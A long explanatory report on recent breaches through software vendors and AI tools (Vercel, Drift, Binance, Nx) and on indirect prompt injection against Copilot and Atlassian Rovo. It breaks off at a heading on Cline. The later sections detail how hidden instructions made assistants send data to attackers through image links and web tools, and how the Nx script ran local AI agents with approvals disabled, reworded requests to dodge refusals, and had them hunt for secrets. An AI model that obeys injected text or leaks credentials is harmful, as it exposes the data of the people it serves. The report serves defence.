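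Ordinary and sensitive variables differed in who could get a value decrypted. Vercel's *Sensitive env vars*, a lesson for developers, explains that an ordinary variable stays readable to anyone with access to the project. An intruder with enough access inside Vercel could therefore have the system decrypt it. Once a customer has saved a sensitive variable, the customer's program can use it, but nobody can view it again, including the person who entered it. Encryption in storage stops a thief who copies the disk, but not one who has taken over an account that is entitled to see the decrypted value.

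An attacker who can change a program can still make it reveal sensitive variables such as passwords, because the program has to receive them to use them. This may be one reason Vercel told customers to look for suspicious recent deployments, meaning new versions of their programs.

At the time of the attack, developers had to mark each sensitive variable, and a database password stayed readable if they forgot. According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, they must now choose between "Config", which stays readable, and "Secret", which does not. This is better than a switch that developers can overlook. But Vercel also removed a setting that let a team require the sensitive type for all variables in its live systems, so a developer who picks Config for a password creates the same exposure as before.

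A company should make the unreadable type its default for any value that gives access to another system. That would have prevented most of the known harm to Vercel's customers. It is less convenient, because staff can't look up a saved value when something breaks. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* also notes that a Secret can't be converted back into a Config variable. Staff have to delete it and enter the value again, so they need to keep a copy somewhere else that is safe.

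The same default would have done less against the Drift thefts, because Drift's software had to be able to use the customers' tokens and the attacker was inside the systems where it ran. Encryption would have helped only if the attacker couldn't also reach the decryption key. The passwords in Cloudflare's support cases were in ordinary text fields, where no such setting applied. To protect them, a company would have to search incoming messages for secrets and delete any it found, but the search would miss some and occasionally remove something support staff need.

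### Approving, narrowing and removing connections

The Vercel attack depended on an employee being able to connect an unknown product to a work account without asking anyone. If an administrator had needed to approve each connection, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, they would have seen that a consumer product would get full access to a Vercel account, and could have stopped the attack by refusing.

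Requiring approval for outside tools would probably not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the victims had chosen Drift knowingly. Salesloft had passed a security questionnaire from Zscaler, a security company that lost data in the attack. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had probably passed hundreds of others (*Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*). A questionnaire records what a vendor says about its security, so it can't reveal an intruder the vendor hasn't noticed. Reviews also take staff time, so a company can quickly approve requests for a few harmless permissions and save full reviews for tools that request access to mail, files or customer records.

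Narrow scopes would have reduced the damage in both attacks. Drift's tokens let the attacker read accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases. A website chatbot that passes enquiries to the sales team probably needs to create records and look up a few existing ones, but not to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to apply least privilege to every outside application and never to connect a vendor through an administrator's account.

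The security company Sophos went further and used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce. Sophos says in *Salesloft Drift Security Incident* (2025) that this greatly reduced the risk to customer data. However, a chatbot without the connection can't recognise an existing customer or file an enquiry by itself.

At Vercel, a token limited to a few chosen documents would have given the attacker much less access. Outsiders can't tell whether that would have stopped the attack, because Vercel hasn't explained how the attacker used the token to take control of the whole Workspace account. Narrow scopes are also harder to insist on with AI agents than with most software, because vendors are often selling the ability to work across a user's mail, files and calendar. A company that insists on them may have to give up features or choose another product.

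Removing unused connections takes less work. Secureworks, a company owned by Sophos, shut down its Drift account and all its connections in April 2025, so it had no connection for the thieves to use when the thefts began in August. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July but planned to keep its token active until the end of August, to make sure nothing still depended on it. Before then, the attacker used the token to take customers' names, contact details, licence information and the text of some support cases.

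A company can revoke a tool's token on the day it stops using the tool, and reconnect it if something fails. Zscaler's caution was reasonable, since revoking a token can break a process that everyone has forgotten, but a few hours' interruption would have harmed Zscaler less than the theft did. Revoking the token this way would have helped Vercel only if the employee had already stopped using AI Office Suite, and neither company has said whether the employee had.

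### Making a stolen token harder to use

A company can also assume that someone will eventually steal a vendor's tokens, and try to make the stolen tokens useless. The simplest method is to make tokens expire or to replace them often. After the attack, Cloudflare decided to issue new secrets every week to all the services connected to its Salesforce database.

In Cloudflare's own loss, about four and a half days passed between the attacker's first login and the export. If Cloudflare had already been replacing the token every seven days, a replacement would have fallen in that period about two times in three (4.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 64%) and locked him out. He had time to explore before exporting, but the export itself took only three minutes, so an attacker who expects the token to expire can export first and look through the data later. The attacker may also still be inside the vendor's systems and take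 the new token.

Short credential lifetimes might have helped Vercel if the employee had been required to reapprove the connection each month, because a forgotten grant would have lapsed. They would have done little if the employee used the product every day. Replacing credentials frequently also requires automation, and the connection stops working when that automation fails.

Restricting where a token works from stopped the Drift attacker in at least one case. Okta, a login software company that used Drift, was one of the targets. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) explains that the company had set its Salesforce database to accept connections only from approved IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network. The attacker had Okta's token but connected from an address that wasn't on the list, so Salesforce refused the connection. Okta's logs showed a short burst of attempts.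 Its security chief, David Bradbury, suspects that a single script was trying all the victims' tokens in turn and moved on when one failed.

Okta's restrictions worked again a few months later. Starting in late October 2025, thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used them to attack Salesforce databases in the same way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that Okta was also a Gainsight customer and lost nothing. Okta sells security products, so it has reason to advertise its success, but Zscaler, which did lose data, drew the same lesson about limiting addresses.

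Few companies had taken this precaution, because it is laborious. Someone has to get a list of IP addresses from each vendor, enter it by hand and test that nothing breaks, which Bradbury says can take days or weeks. Salesloft and Gainsight had made their addresses available before the attacks, but many online services give customers no way to restrict access by address. To restrict its own staff's access as well, Okta had to route all their connections through a private network with fixed addresses.

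The same rule might have blocked the token stolen from Context.ai, if Google's settings allowed it for that application. Vercel would also have needed a list of the addresses to expect, and Context.ai's agents reached users' applications through another company's service. Nobody would have drawn up that list for a tool that one employee had connected without telling anyone.

An address list also fails against an attacker who sends requests from the vendor's own servers. The Drift attacker had been inside Drift's AWS systems, so a more careful thief might have tried this. Bradbury prefers a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties each token to the program that requested it. The program signs every request with a private cryptographic key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without the right signature. A copied token is useless without the key, so the vendor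 has to store the key where an intruder can't read it. Both the vendor and the service have to build DPoP into their products, so a customer can't switch it on alone but can ask for it before signing a contract.

### Settling how fast the vendor must report

The Drift attacker had finished exporting data by the time Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, so faster warnings would not have prevented the thefts, but they would have given customers more time to replace the keys in the stolen data before the attacker could use them. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the revocation and six days after the attacker stole its support cases.

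Context.ai had no contract with Vercel, so it had no contractual duty to report anything to Vercel. Even if it had, a typical clause requiring vendors to report confirmed thefts of customer data might not have applied, because in March Context.ai had found the break-in but not the theft of the tokens. A better clause would require the vendor to warn the customer as soon as it finds an intruder in any system that holds the customer's tokens, whether or not it can show that the intruder took them. With such a warning, Vercel could have revoked the token weeks before it published its bulletin. The contract should also require the vendor to list the tokens and keys it holds, so that the customer knows what to revoke.

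Vendors still vary greatly in how quickly they tell customers about a breach. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) compares what Fireworks customers have disclosed. Uber heard from its provider after three days, and the software company Notion heard from Fireworks after 27. Notion's delay was nine days if its data was lost in a second intrusion on 24 October. On 7 October, before Uber was notified, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read Uber drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts.

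In another case, the market-intelligence company Klue noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June 2026. Thieves had used its OAuth tokens to reach customers' Salesforce data, and at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed they were affected (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). Klue says it kept customers informed by email and in meetings. It explained the breach publicly a week later, after other companies had begun publishing reports (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). A contract that requires prompt notice could help customers respond sooner than if they learned of a breach from another victim's blog.

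Responding to early warnings takes work, and some will be false alarms. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might have to check 500 to 1,500 of them. Early warnings are also often incomplete. Salesloft's first notices covered only Salesforce, and a customer who relied on them alone would have left other stolen tokens active. It is safer to revoke all the access a vendor holds at the first warning and reconnect services later. A large vendor may also refuse to negotiate its terms with a small customer, who can then only decide whether to give the vendor access at all.

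### Are these AI attacks at all?

One could fairly call these ordinary breaches of software vendors. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* points out that the Vercel attack involved no hidden instructions and no fault in a language model, and blames a "decades-old pattern" in which a vendor collects powerful, long-lived tokens in one place. Arcade sells security tools for AI agents, so one might have expected it to stress what was new. The description also fits Drift, whose tokens would have been just as valuable if it had been a simple contact form. Rauch did suspect that the Vercel attackers had used AI to work faster, but he based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, which a skilled team without AI might also have had.

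The objection is right about how the attacks worked, but AI products add to the number of such connections and to what each one exposes. An agent that prepares a presentation from someone's files, mail and calendar asks for more access than most older office tools did, and an employee can connect it in a minute without going through the purchasing department. AI vendors also hold a lot of text, some of which contains secrets. After the Fireworks intrusion, the coding company Cursor said that a key it had given Fireworks gave access to stored records from its coding agents. Some of these records contained credentials, which led to a tampered extension for the coding tool Claude Code being available through Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours.

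Keys to AI models have also become worth stealing for their own sake, because thieves can resell the use of an expensive model while the owner pays the bill. This is known as LLMjacking, and Fireworks attributes its intrusion to a group that does it. In May, the AI monitoring company Braintrust told customers to replace their keys after an intruder got into one of its AWS accounts, according to *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported three more breached vendors in November and described hackers collecting AI access tokens for resale.

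Detecting hostile prompts would not have prevented any of these thefts. The controls that worked are older than most of the products involved. Okta began requiring address restrictions and similar measures from its critical suppliers in late 2023, and it did not need a special version of them for an AI chatbot.

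## Protecting internal AI tools when an employee's computer is compromised

An intruder who takes over an employee's computer can steal data through the company's own AI tools, even if the company has vetted every outside vendor. Malicious software usually runs with the employee's permissions, so it can use every program the employee is logged in to, including AI assistants and agents. The intruder can then do anything those tools are permitted to do, without exploiting a flaw in the model or planting a hidden instruction.

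### How an intruder inherits a tool's permissions

An employee typically logs in to an AI tool once, and the tool keeps a session or token on the computer. An attacker who controls that computer can type requests into the tool, run it from a script, or copy the token and use it elsewhere. Suppose the account manager whose assistant summarises clients' emails opens an infected file. The attacker can ask the assistant for messages that mention passwords, and it will search the mail, the company chat and the customer database just as it would for the manager.

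An intruder on an employee's computer can enter requests as the user, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions, such as those planted in an email, won't detect them. A model may refuse an openly criminal request, but the intruder can reword it as something an employee might ask. Many coding agents also require the user's approval before they run a command or change a file. This lets users catch the agent's mistakes, but an intruder can approve the action or turn off the approval requirement.

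How much the intruder gains depends on whose permissions the tool uses. If it uses the employee's, the intruder could have reached the same data without it, but more slowly, because he would have had to learn where the company keeps things. If the tool has its own, more powerful account, or can run commands on other machines, the intruder can use it to reach data and systems the employee can't. A company should therefore find out which of its internal AI tools have more access than the people who use them.

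### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. The fullest account comes from Binance (2026), which published its initial findings on 3 November and said that its investigation was continuing and that some technical details would stay confidential.

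The preparation began in June. An engineer who helped run Binance's wallets, called Engineer A in the findings, searched online for a popular AI coding tool to install and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Apple computers. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the copy came from a malicious search advertisement. Binance's security staff noticed something wrong, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but the attackers had already learned Engineer A's role and who worked on the same team.

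In September someone posing as a project director contacted another employee, Engineer B, through a genuine recruitment site. A supposed HR representative interviewed him by video and shared a social media account full of personal photographs to win his trust. A second interviewer, who claimed to be the chief executive of a company that didn't exist, told him near the end of the interview to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. Malicious code in the assignment ran during setup, replaced part of a legitimate development tool and let the attackers send commands to the machine. The computer's security software didn't detect it.

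On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of Engineer C, who wrote wallet software, and Engineer A. On Engineer A's computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

They used it nine days later. According to the findings Muncaster quotes, between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC on 29 October they logged on to Engineer C's computer, deployed a container with Engineer A's stolen credentials and started a malicious script. This let them use Binance's wallet-signing service, which produces the digital signatures that authorise transfers. They could then move money outside the normal withdrawal process.

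Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours of the theft, said there was no sign that any wallet's private key had leaked. If that is right, the attackers got the service to sign for them without taking the keys. The same weakness exposed ordinary variables at Vercel, where an intruder could get the system to decrypt their values.

Reports differ on how long the withdrawals lasted. The four-minute figure covers only the first large transfers, in which 233.46 million units of the currency XRP left five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet) between 20:05 and 20:09. Futurism's early coverage gave a figure of 20 minutes. By Binance's timeline, the last unauthorised transfer became final at 23:56, three hours and 51 minutes after the first. The attackers had submitted that transfer earlier, so they may have stopped somewhat sooner.

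Binance suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued because the attackers had used the signing service to give their own program partial control over one of the hot wallets. That permission was recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, outside Binance's systems, so it stayed valid after Binance shut down its own services. Staff had to devise a special procedure to cancel it, partly because no single key controlled the wallet, and they finished at 00:10. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that Binance had replaced all the missing assets from its own funds by 13 November.

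### What Binance has not explained

Binance has not said what the AI tool was, what staff used it for, whose permissions it had or what the attackers did with it. This is the most important gap in the public record. Binance's list of the attackers' techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean that they altered the tool, but the account of 20 October says only that they accessed it.

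Several explanations are possible, and each would need a different fix. The tool might have been able to run commands on colleagues' machines. It might have found passwords for those machines in old messages, or the attackers might have used it to put malicious code somewhere the other engineers would run it. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the old controls were too loose but doesn't prove it.

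Some press reports go further than the evidence. In Binance's account, the AI tool got the attackers only as far as two engineers' computers, and they reached the exchange's wallets with stolen credentials. But *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) states that they used the tool to take control of the wallets. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests. But the malware was in Homebrew, and the AI coding tool was only the reason for the download. An engineer looking for other software could have clicked on the same kind of advertisement. *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) points out that the findings also don't show an AI system planning or carrying out the theft by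 itself.

An independent review might settle some of this. Binance has hired Mandiant, the Google firm that investigated the Drift thefts, along with the blockchain security company SlowMist and the Vietnamese company Verichains, to review its procedures and infrastructure. They had published no results by 26 November, and nobody has promised that the review will describe the AI tool. The account may well change again, since Binance's first statement mentioned one engineer's laptop and the findings four days later involved three engineers' computers.

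### The ordinary controls that failed

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says that "none of it required a model." His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but his description matches Binance's own account of the sequence.

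The findings point to a gap at almost every step.

| What the attackers did | What should have stopped or slowed them |
|---|---|
| June: got a tampered installer onto Engineer A's computer | A company-approved source for developers' software |
| September: got Engineer B to run a "coding test" at work | A block on unknown programs |
| September to October: stayed on Engineer B's computer | Detection of the malware or of its outside connections |
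| 20 October: reached two more computers through the AI tool | Separation between employees' machines |
| 29 October: deployed a container with a stolen token | A narrower token, or a second approval |
| 29 October: had the signing service authorise transfers | Limits inside the signing service |

Defenders had plenty of time to detect this attack, which took about five months. The malware was on Engineer B's computer for at least 20 days before the attackers used the AI tool, and the theft came nine days after that. On the day of the theft, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer almost three hours before the first transfer. Other attacks may be faster. Nguyen Le Thanh, the founder of Verichains, told Tuoi Tre News that AI now lets hackers move between systems in hours or minutes instead of weeks.

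The June clean-up was sensible but incomplete. Binance changed Engineer A's credentials, but in October the attackers found a powerful token on the engineer's replacement computer. Changing credentials locks out anyone who stole the old ones, but it doesn't stop employees from keeping powerful credentials on their laptops. The attackers also knew which engineers to target, and new passwords don't change that. A company can watch those employees' computers more closely, since an attacker who has failed once with a valuable target is likely to try again.

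Unknown programs are harder to block on developers' computers than on those of most staff, because developers download and run code as part of their job. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. He still wants companies to control what can run on them and what permissions their users have.

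### The Nx attack of August 2025

Fourteen months before the Binance theft, a real attack on far more computers had raised the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools. Segal is therefore mistaken in calling the theft the first large incident to raise it in the public record.

Programmers download Nx, a tool for building and organising JavaScript projects, millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions, which stayed available for a little over five hours. When a programmer installed one, a script collected access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallet files and posted them in a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The repositories' names began with "s1ngularity", which became the name of the attack.

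The script also checked whether the computer had a command-line AI agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and instructed it to search the disk for wallets, keys and other sensitive files and list their locations. The agent already had the programmer's permission to read those files, so the attackers didn't have to trick it with hidden text or break into an AI company.

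The cloud-security company Wiz counted about 1,700 users whose secrets leaked in the first wave. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. In all, Wiz found that the attack affected 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in the published data.

The AI step did not always work, because many of the computers had no such agent and, where there was one, the model sometimes refused. Wiz found that the attackers kept rewriting their request during the attack, and that adding the words "penetration testing", meaning an authorised attempt to break in, led to more refusals. Refusals that depend on such a phrase are a weak defence, because the next attacker can leave it out.

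Most of the damage probably didn't depend on AI. Ordinary code in the same script took the GitHub tokens that made the second wave possible. The script already ran with the programmer's permissions, so the AI agents gave it no new access. They mainly saved the attackers from having to write a thorough file search. The Binance case is more worrying, even though so little is known about it, because the AI tool helped the attackers get from one person's computer to two others.

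### An accident with live passwords

An AI tool can expose secrets on a computer even when no one has broken into it. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports an accident that began with a routine code review. An AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. It had repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions. The leaked credentials included passwords for production systems and tokens for HR systems.

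TechRadar published the report on 22 November 2026 and files it under NordLayer, a network-security company, and its product AI Scout. The account therefore probably comes from NordLayer rather than from the organisation whose passwords leaked. NordLayer would have a commercial reason to publicise such a case, and a single anecdote can't show how common these accidents are.

It is plausible, though, that an assistant that lacks a setting will look for it where programmers keep settings, and they often keep passwords there too. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the passwords leave the computer as soon as the assistant reads them, and a copy may stay in the chat history. Telling the assistant not to do it again may not affect the next session, which often starts with no memory of the last. Keeping passwords out of the places the assistant can read is more reliable.

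### Limiting what the AI tool can do

To prevent a theft like the one at Binance, a company can start by giving the AI tool an identity separate from the employee's. Makhana Mornings notes that CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, recommended separate identities and limited privileges for AI agents on 15 October, five days before the attackers used Binance's tool.

At Binance, a separate identity for the AI tool would have helped only if it had come with narrow permissions. If a tool has its own powerful account, anyone who can type into the tool, including an intruder, can use that account's permissions. The tool should therefore act only where both its own account and the employee's have permission, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Under that rule, if Engineer B had no right to reach the wallet engineers' computers, the tool could not have reached them for him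 either. With a separate identity, Binance's logs might also have shown an AI tool connecting to two wallet engineers' computers, which could have alerted the company.

Requiring a fresh login for risky actions would make a hijacked session less useful to an intruder. The employee could still ask the tool questions freely, but would have to prove their identity again before it ran a command on a server or opened a store of passwords. A password and a code typed on an infected computer aren't enough, because the malware can copy them or wait for the employee to finish logging in. A physical security key that the employee has to touch is much better, since a remote intruder can't touch it. The intruder might still trick the employee into touching the key at the wrong moment, which is easier if the tool requires a touch 30 times a day. The company should therefore require it only for the few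 actions that could do the most harm.

This might have stopped the attackers on 20 October, depending on what they asked the tool to do. It would have stopped the deployment on 29 October only if the deployment system had required a login as well as the token. Like the tokens stolen from Drift, deployment tokens usually work without a person logging in.

The most direct defence against the Binance sequence is to prevent an AI tool from reaching colleagues' machines. Few Binance engineers had direct access to the wallets, according to a person familiar with the hack quoted in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Engineer B's computer was so valuable to the attackers because it led to the computers of engineers who did. If the tool had been able to act only on its user's computer, the attackers would have needed another way to reach those computers. They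 might have found one, but it would have taken time and given Binance another chance to notice them.

Blocking direct connections may not be enough. If an AI tool can change a shared code project, a colleague may later download and run the change. The same is true of shared settings that other people's AI agents load when they start. To check an internal tool, security staff should list everything it can write and find out which of those things other people's computers will run. Some tools, such as those for IT support, have to reach many machines. A company can restrict them to a few administrators, who use them from computers not used for email or browsing.

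### Keeping secrets and unknown code off work computers

The Nx script, the coding assistant and the Binance attackers all found valuable secrets on someone's computer. Companies can keep most of these secrets in a central service that issues a short-lived credential when an employee needs one, or that carries out the action itself so that the credential never reaches the laptop. This is somewhat inconvenient for staff, who can't deploy anything when the service is down, and the service itself becomes a target.

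At Binance, the attackers would then have found no lasting deployment token on Engineer A's computer. The theft came nine days after that computer was compromised, so a 24-hour token copied on the first day would have expired. But the attackers controlled the machine and could have waited for a new token. The company could also have tied the token to Engineer A's computer, so that it would have failed on Engineer C's machine, from which the attackers used the stolen credentials. They might have worked from Engineer A's machine instead, so this defence needs the fresh login as well.

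Segal mainly advises running unknown code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He says this "costs nothing and removes the entire attack", whether or not the user noticed anything wrong. That is nearly true of the September step. If Engineer B had opened the assignment in a virtual machine with no company logins, no shared folders and no route to the internal network, the malware would have had very little to steal and no way to spread. A virtual machine that shares the laptop's files and network connections gives much less protection.

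The advice would have helped less in June. Engineer A wanted Homebrew on the work computer itself and thought it was the real program. The programmers who installed the malicious Nx versions also trusted the software, with good reason. For software like this, a company can run its own store of approved programs and make employees wait a few days for new versions. That delay would have protected the programmers from the malicious Nx versions, which were available for only a few hours. It also holds up urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to make exceptions.

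Any rule about unknown code also has to work for an employee who is secretly looking for another job. Engineer B could hardly have asked the security team to check a coding test from a rival employer. Segal points out that an employee who suspects such a test has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it reveals the job search. He stresses that he doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He wants companies to announce in advance that they won't punish anyone for reporting a suspicious test. The promise is easy to make and could lead to a warning weeks before the malware does any harm, but employees may not believe it until they have seen the company keep it. A company could also let staff run unknown code on a disposable machine without giving a reason.

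### Requiring a second person for irreversible actions

Cryptocurrency transfers are very hard to reverse, so the last defence is to require another person's approval before the system carries out a large one. At Binance, such approval was warranted both for deploying new software next to the wallet-signing service and for moving huge sums out of the wallets. Binance's internal alert came only after the XRP had gone, so a check triggered by an alert would have been too late to save the XRP.

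The approver should come from a different team than the requester and approve on a separate device that shows exactly what will happen. The attackers controlled the computers of Engineers A and C, who both worked on the wallets. If Binance had let either of them approve the other's deployments, the attackers could have supplied both the request and the approval. The AI tool must not be able to give the approval either, because an intruder could ask it to.

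The signing service itself also has to enforce the rule. The attackers bypassed the normal withdrawal process, so an approval step there would have had no effect. The rule must cover permission changes as well as transfers, because the attackers kept moving assets through a permission they had granted to their own program. Binance says it is reviewing which transactions its signing rules cover.

An exchange can't have a person approve every withdrawal, since customers make them around the clock and expect their money within minutes. It can approve small withdrawals automatically, up to an hourly total, and hold the rest for a person to approve. Customers would sometimes wait longer on busy days, and the exchange would need staff to approve withdrawals at night. A thief could still take the hourly total each hour until someone noticed. But the exchange would know roughly how much it could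 lose in an hour, and the limit would apply regardless of which internal AI tool the attackers used or how they used it.

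## How hidden instructions in ordinary content make an AI system leak data

An attacker can get data out of an AI system without a stolen token or control of an employee's computer by hiding instructions in content the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model, and knowing the victim's email address is often enough. Researchers have demonstrated the attack on many widely used products, but there is much less evidence of criminals stealing data with it.

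### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. When an account manager asks for a summary of a client's emails, the developer can label them as emails, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. Developers also train models to give a stranger's text less weight than the user's request, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in an email but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them.

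The client could therefore use white letters on a white background to ask for the contents of the manager's other messages. The manager wouldn't see the request, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text and might follow it.

A model can't ignore every instruction in an email, because many emails are meant to make requests. For example, an outsider might write, "Please send the revised quote by Friday." The manager wants that request in the summary, and may want an agent to act on it. Whether to follow such a request depends on who wrote it and what the user would want, and the model can't determine either from the wording alone.

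Engineers often compare this problem to SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly 30 years. David C of Britain's NCSC considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same fix will work. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead can change the command, and may read or alter the whole database.

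Programmers fix this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever goes in the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, so the programmer only has to keep them apart.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. This looks like SQL injection, but a language model, unlike a database, has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can scan for attacks, train the model to favour real instructions or mark which text is data. He thinks these defences all try to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one, so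 he doubts that developers will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

His argument is about current models, so it might not apply to a future model with a different design. But so far, researchers have kept finding new routes after vendors closed the old ones.

### EchoLeak

The best documented demonstration on a major office product is EchoLeak, which researchers at the company Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. It was a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, meaning that it needed no mistaken click or approval by the victim. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct its stages from Aim's findings:

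1. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for hostile instructions, but this text read like an ordinary business request to the employee, and the classifier let it through.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as a project. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal messages and files.
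3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes the most sensitive details from its context into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed links in a less common notation.
4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's app tries to load it automatically. The app allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

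The last stage works because a web server can record every address that anyone requests from it. If the address contains a line from a confidential file, the attacker can read that line in the server's log, even if no image exists. At most, the employee would have noticed a picture that failed to load. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't identify the email as the source of the problem.

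Access controls didn't help, because the employee was allowed to open everything Copilot read. These controls don't stop Copilot from putting a stranger's email in the same context as confidential files.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June, and the flaw was catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports that, according to Microsoft, attackers had not obtained any sensitive user data through the flaw. Microsoft runs the service and can examine its logs, so its statement is better evidence than a lack of customer reports, though the company also has an interest in saying that no data was taken.

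Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in the sense that it worked on a product in commercial use. It was also less new than its publicity suggested. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

### SearchLeak and Rovo

Thirteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a similar way to extract data from Copilot became public. The Next Web reports that the security company Varonis found a chain of three bugs, which it named SearchLeak, in Copilot's enterprise search. An attacker could have used it to steal emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked one link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that check for suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it.

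According to Varonis, in an account that the Cloud Security Alliance republished, Copilot treated part of the link's text as a user request. An image in the answer then loaded before Copilot's filter had cleaned the answer, and a service of Microsoft's search engine Bing got the image request past the rule on approved sites. The instructions came in a link the user clicked, not in content Copilot retrieved, so SearchLeak was not strictly an indirect injection. But the data left much as it did in EchoLeak, through an image and a trusted Microsoft service, with Bing in place of Teams. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, registered it as CVE-2026-42824 in June 2026 and fixed it. Like EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw of April 2026, SearchLeak was a demonstration by researchers.

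In August 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Rovo, an AI agent from the software company Atlassian. Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide to managing tickets and asks Rovo to organise the team's tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as asked, but hidden instructions in the guide make it add what it finds to a web address that belongs to the attacker and open that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and documents in their server's log.

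In EchoLeak the user's app sent the data by loading an image, whereas Rovo sent it with its own tool for opening web pages, without asking for approval. A user who later reopened the chat would see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the theft. PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, although its victim uploaded the poisoned file. It says text in a support ticket or a connected service could have had the same effect without an upload.

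The attack also worked when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web, but Rovo could still open a web address. An administrator could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that Rovo had no way to send data out over the web. The safe way to check such a setting is to turn web search off and then ask the agent to open a page.

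PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May. It says that Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, then didn't reply to repeated messages for more than two months, and that Rovo was still vulnerable at publication. PromptArmor sells assessments of AI vendors, so such findings help its business, but it published screenshots of each stage, including the stolen tickets in the server's log. It also reports that Rovo displays images in its answers, which gives attackers a second way to extract data. PromptArmor has published similar attacks on OpenAI's Codex, the email program Superhuman and the chat service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

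### Cline, February 2026

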